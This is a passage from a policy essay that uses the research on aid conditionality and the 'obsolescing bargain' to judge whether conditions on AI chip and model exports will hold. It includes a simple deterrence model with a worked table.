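A government may also need a condition even when it wants the reform. Dreher describes models in which a government uses a condition to commit itself to a policy, because investors would otherwise expect it to change course later. A health minister might likewise want sealed weights so that a future interior minister could not order engineers to train the refusals away. Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, agrees that conditions cannot produce lasting reform in an unwilling country, but argues that aid has still had a useful influence on policy choices. Such influence seems most plausible in divided governments like Kenya's.

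### Why lenders keep paying

Jakob Svensson, who had studied World Bank loans with David Dollar, explained in *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (2006) why a donor may pay a government that has broken its promises.

Donors usually allocate money to each country first and decide later whether to release it. By then the money typically has no other use, so withholding it doesn't let officials spend more elsewhere. Aid agencies also tend to reward spending. Svensson cites a study of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, in which only 2% of the staff interviewed said that promotion depended on how well their past projects had performed. Many of Sida's country departments made as much as 40% of their payments in the last two months of the budget cycle. A recipient that understands this has little reason to fear a donor's threat to withhold money.

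If Svensson is right, payments should be unrelated to reform. He tested this on about 200 adjustment programmes and found that governments that carried out the agreed reforms received no larger a share of the promised money than those that did not. He calls the evidence preliminary. Part of the pattern could also reflect sensible decisions by lenders to forgive governments whose reforms failed because of a drought or a fall in export prices.

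Svensson's *When is foreign aid policy credible* identifies another weakness. Donors give partly according to need, so a government that reduces poverty may receive less aid afterwards. Recipients who expect this have less reason to reform.

Kenya's 1982 loan fits the theory well, because the Bank released the delayed tranche in return for only an assurance. The later cases fit less well, because lenders suspended aid to Kenya in 1991 and to Chad in 2006. But both suspensions came during a large public dispute, when continuing the aid would have been embarrassing too.

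Enforcing conditions should be easier for AI exporters than for aid donors with budgets to spend, because if the United States refuses chips to G42, NVIDIA can sell them to someone else as long as demand is strong. A better parallel for the Gulf is *Company interests and foreign aid policy*, which models a recipient dealing with two donors and a company from each donor's country. The recipient can award contracts to companies from the donor that doesn't enforce its conditions, which gives companies a reason to press their own governments to keep paying. Emirati investment in America and lobbying by American chip and cloud companies could weaken export conditions in a similar way.

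Svensson also proposed a remedy in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done* (2003). A donor would promise a sum to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performed. Money withheld from one country would go to another, so the donor's officials could refuse to pay a country without wasting the money. Comparing the countries would also help the donor tell a broken promise from a shock that had hit all of them.

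The Commerce Department could try this with chips by setting one total for the Gulf and dividing it among G42, Humain and Qatar's QAI according to their security records. Svensson's scheme assumes that recipients do not collude, and managers in donor agencies might resist losing their discretion. A more basic obstacle for chips is that the department has published no measure of compliance for ranking the three companies. The department would also have to restore a limit on G42's purchases.

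### Who gains power after an investment

Raymond Vernon of Harvard developed the theory of the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) describe how it works in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Before a mining company invests, it can choose between countries, so governments offer it good terms. The company cannot move the mine once it is built. Local people learn the business, rivals appear, and high profits make the original terms look too generous. The government then raises taxes or imposes new demands, and may eventually seize the mine. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, quotes Vernon's later summary of the host government's attitude: "What have you done for me lately?"

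Chad's oil project follows this pattern closely, with the World Bank's conditions in place of a company's terms. But Vernon's theory fits mines and oil fields better than factories. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Kobrin concluded that manufacturers did not inevitably lose power to host countries. Where technology kept changing and production was spread across countries, a company's bargaining position would weaken very slowly and might even grow stronger.

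A third of the subsidiaries were in Brazil and Mexico, but allowing for this made little difference to Kobrin's results. His measure of a company's success, the share of the subsidiary it owned, is a more serious limitation for AI. A carmaker can own all of its factory abroad and still have no say over who drives the cars. The study is therefore evidence about bargaining power in general, and only indirectly about whether conditions on use survive.

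Eden and colleagues describe two studies in which technology helped foreign companies keep or improve their bargaining position. In India between 1973 and 1985, foreign companies with more advanced technology were better at protecting their position over a series of negotiations. In Mexico, the government's power over foreign carmakers was greatest when they wanted to enter the market. The carmakers' position improved afterwards because they built ties with local suppliers and could promise further technology.

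A hosted AI service may develop like the Mexican car industry. A ministry that has trained its staff and built its software around one supplier's model will find it harder each year to switch suppliers, while the supplier has few assets in the country for the government to seize. Downloadable weights are at the opposite extreme, because the recipient gets control of the model immediately and without a dispute, whereas a host government had to take over an oil field to control it.

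Kobrin notes that Vernon himself thought companies regained power when their industry's technology became more demanding, and gives the example of oil in deep and difficult waters. An exporter with a much better model next year is in a similar position. But in *Where Are the Multinationals Headed?* (1993), Vernon also wrote that companies seemed bound to lose their technological lead in most products eventually.

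The same essay helps explain why an exporter might prefer to host a model. Vernon asked why so many American companies had opened subsidiaries abroad instead of licensing their technology to local firms. He answered in part that a licensor cannot be sure what the licensee will do with the information, and that license terms are hard to monitor and enforce.

### A simple model of when breaking a condition pays

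Each of the three theories concerns a different part of the recipient's decision, and a small calculation can combine them. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Let c be what it costs the recipient to keep a condition, for example the income it loses by turning away Chinese customers. Let p be the chance that the exporter detects a breach, s the chance that it then acts, and V the value to the recipient of whatever the exporter can still withhold. A recipient that breaks the condition saves c but expects to lose p × s × V. Breaking the condition therefore pays when

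c > p × s × V

Killick's argument is about c, which is low or even negative when the recipient wants the condition. Svensson's is about s, and Vernon's is about V. The table keeps c at 10 throughout.

| Situation | p | s | V | Expected loss | Does a breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter hosts the model and sometimes checks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 100 | 20 | No |
| Exporter hands over the weights | 0.5 | 0.4 | 30 | 6 | Yes |
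| Exporter hands over the weights and can no longer see their use | 0.1 | 0.4 | 30 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Exporter hosts the model but hardly ever checks | 0.1 | 0.4 | 100 | 4 | Yes |
| Exporter hands over the weights, but the recipient badly wants the next model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 70 | 14 | No |
| Exporter threatens a total cut-off it would almost never carry out | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Exporter threatens a small penalty it would nearly always impose | 0.5 | 0.9 | 30 | 13.5 | No |

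Handing over the weights reduces V from 100 to 30 because the recipient can keep using the model and would lose only updates, support and future versions. With the original values of p and s, the condition stops holding when V falls below 50. If the recipient cared less about the forbidden use, so that c was 5, the condition would still hold with V at 30.

The last two rows are the most useful for an exporter. The exporter can deter the breach with a small penalty that it would nearly always impose, but not with a total cut-off that it would rarely dare to use.

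The model treats the recipient as one decision-maker, but Kenya had several. The Treasury needed the loans, while the cereals board benefited from keeping its controls. Suppose the country would lose 20 from a breach, as in the first row, but the board would bear only a fifth of that. The board would then lose 4 and gain 10, so it would break the condition even though the country would be worse off.

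The calculation also assumes that punishment is immediate, but Unit 8200 used Azure for years before it lost access and had about seven weeks' warning after the Guardian's article. A recipient can use such a delay to copy its data or stock up on chips, so V may be much lower by the time the exporter acts.

Finally, the model covers only deliberate breaches. A tax office that unintentionally weakens an AI system's refusals by fine-tuning it on the office's letters has not weighed the benefits of a breach against the penalty, so a heavier penalty would not have stopped it.

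### Where loans are a poor guide to AI

Most loan conditions require a government to act, for example by selling a company or passing a law, whereas refusal training stays in place if the recipient does nothing. A busy or indifferent government is likely to miss a reform deadline but would probably leave a model's refusals alone. This difference favours AI conditions, and it makes the IMF's 54% a poor guide to how many recipients will keep refusals.

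Some conditions on AI lack this advantage. Checking customers and installing security fixes take continuous work, so they resemble the harder loan conditions. Kenya's abolition of price controls is a better parallel for refusals, because prices stayed free unless somebody acted to control them again. But bringing back price controls would have been a public decision that businesses opposed, whereas a few engineers can retrain a model cheaply and without telling anyone.

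However, an exporter that releases weights has less leverage than a lender that pays in instalments, because it has no later instalment to withhold. A loan also creates a debt, which gives the borrower some reason to stay on good terms with the lender. Chad had to repay the World Bank early to end their relationship, whereas someone who has downloaded a free model has no debt to its developer.

Models, like chips, become outdated quickly, which can restore some of the exporter's leverage. If the exporter hosts the next model or seals its weights, it can make access depend on how the recipient used the last one. This has little effect if the developer releases every new model publicly, or if an old one is good enough for the forbidden use.

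Rival suppliers weaken conditions on AI more than they usually weaken conditions on loans. Lenders also compete. Svensson notes that the typical recipient country had 23 official donors in 2000, and that some researchers attribute part of the Marshall Plan's success to there being only one donor. But donors often wait for the IMF's approval, and Kenya's donors suspended aid together in 1991. AI companies have acted together less. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Unit 8200 found another host. The problem is smaller for chips, because the US government can impose the same rule on every exporter of advanced American chips.

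Borrowers and AI buyers also differ. Governments often go to the IMF in a crisis, and some will sign almost anything. Their promises may be insincere, and they need the lender less as the crisis passes. The UAE was under no such pressure when it negotiated for chips. A rich buyer with time to choose will probably accept fewer conditions, but is more likely to intend to keep them. The record of loans may therefore understate how well such buyers will comply and overstate what an exporter can get them to sign. A poor country that depends on American financing for its first large data centre would be more like the usual borrower.

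The loan cases probably understate how hard it is to monitor conditions on downloaded models, because the World Bank could at least read Chad's amended law. They overstate the difficulty for hosted models, where automatic checks on individual requests give far more detail than a review every six months.

Lenders can also argue that their conditions benefit the borrower, and the IMF's definition of ownership depends on the borrower's officials believing this. But many conditions on AI exports mainly protect someone other than the recipient. The ban on Chinese customers serves American security and loses G42 business, and a ban on mass surveillance protects people whom the recipient's government may see as a threat. Recipients are less likely to adopt such conditions as their own than a rule that the system must refuse to help their citizens build bombs.
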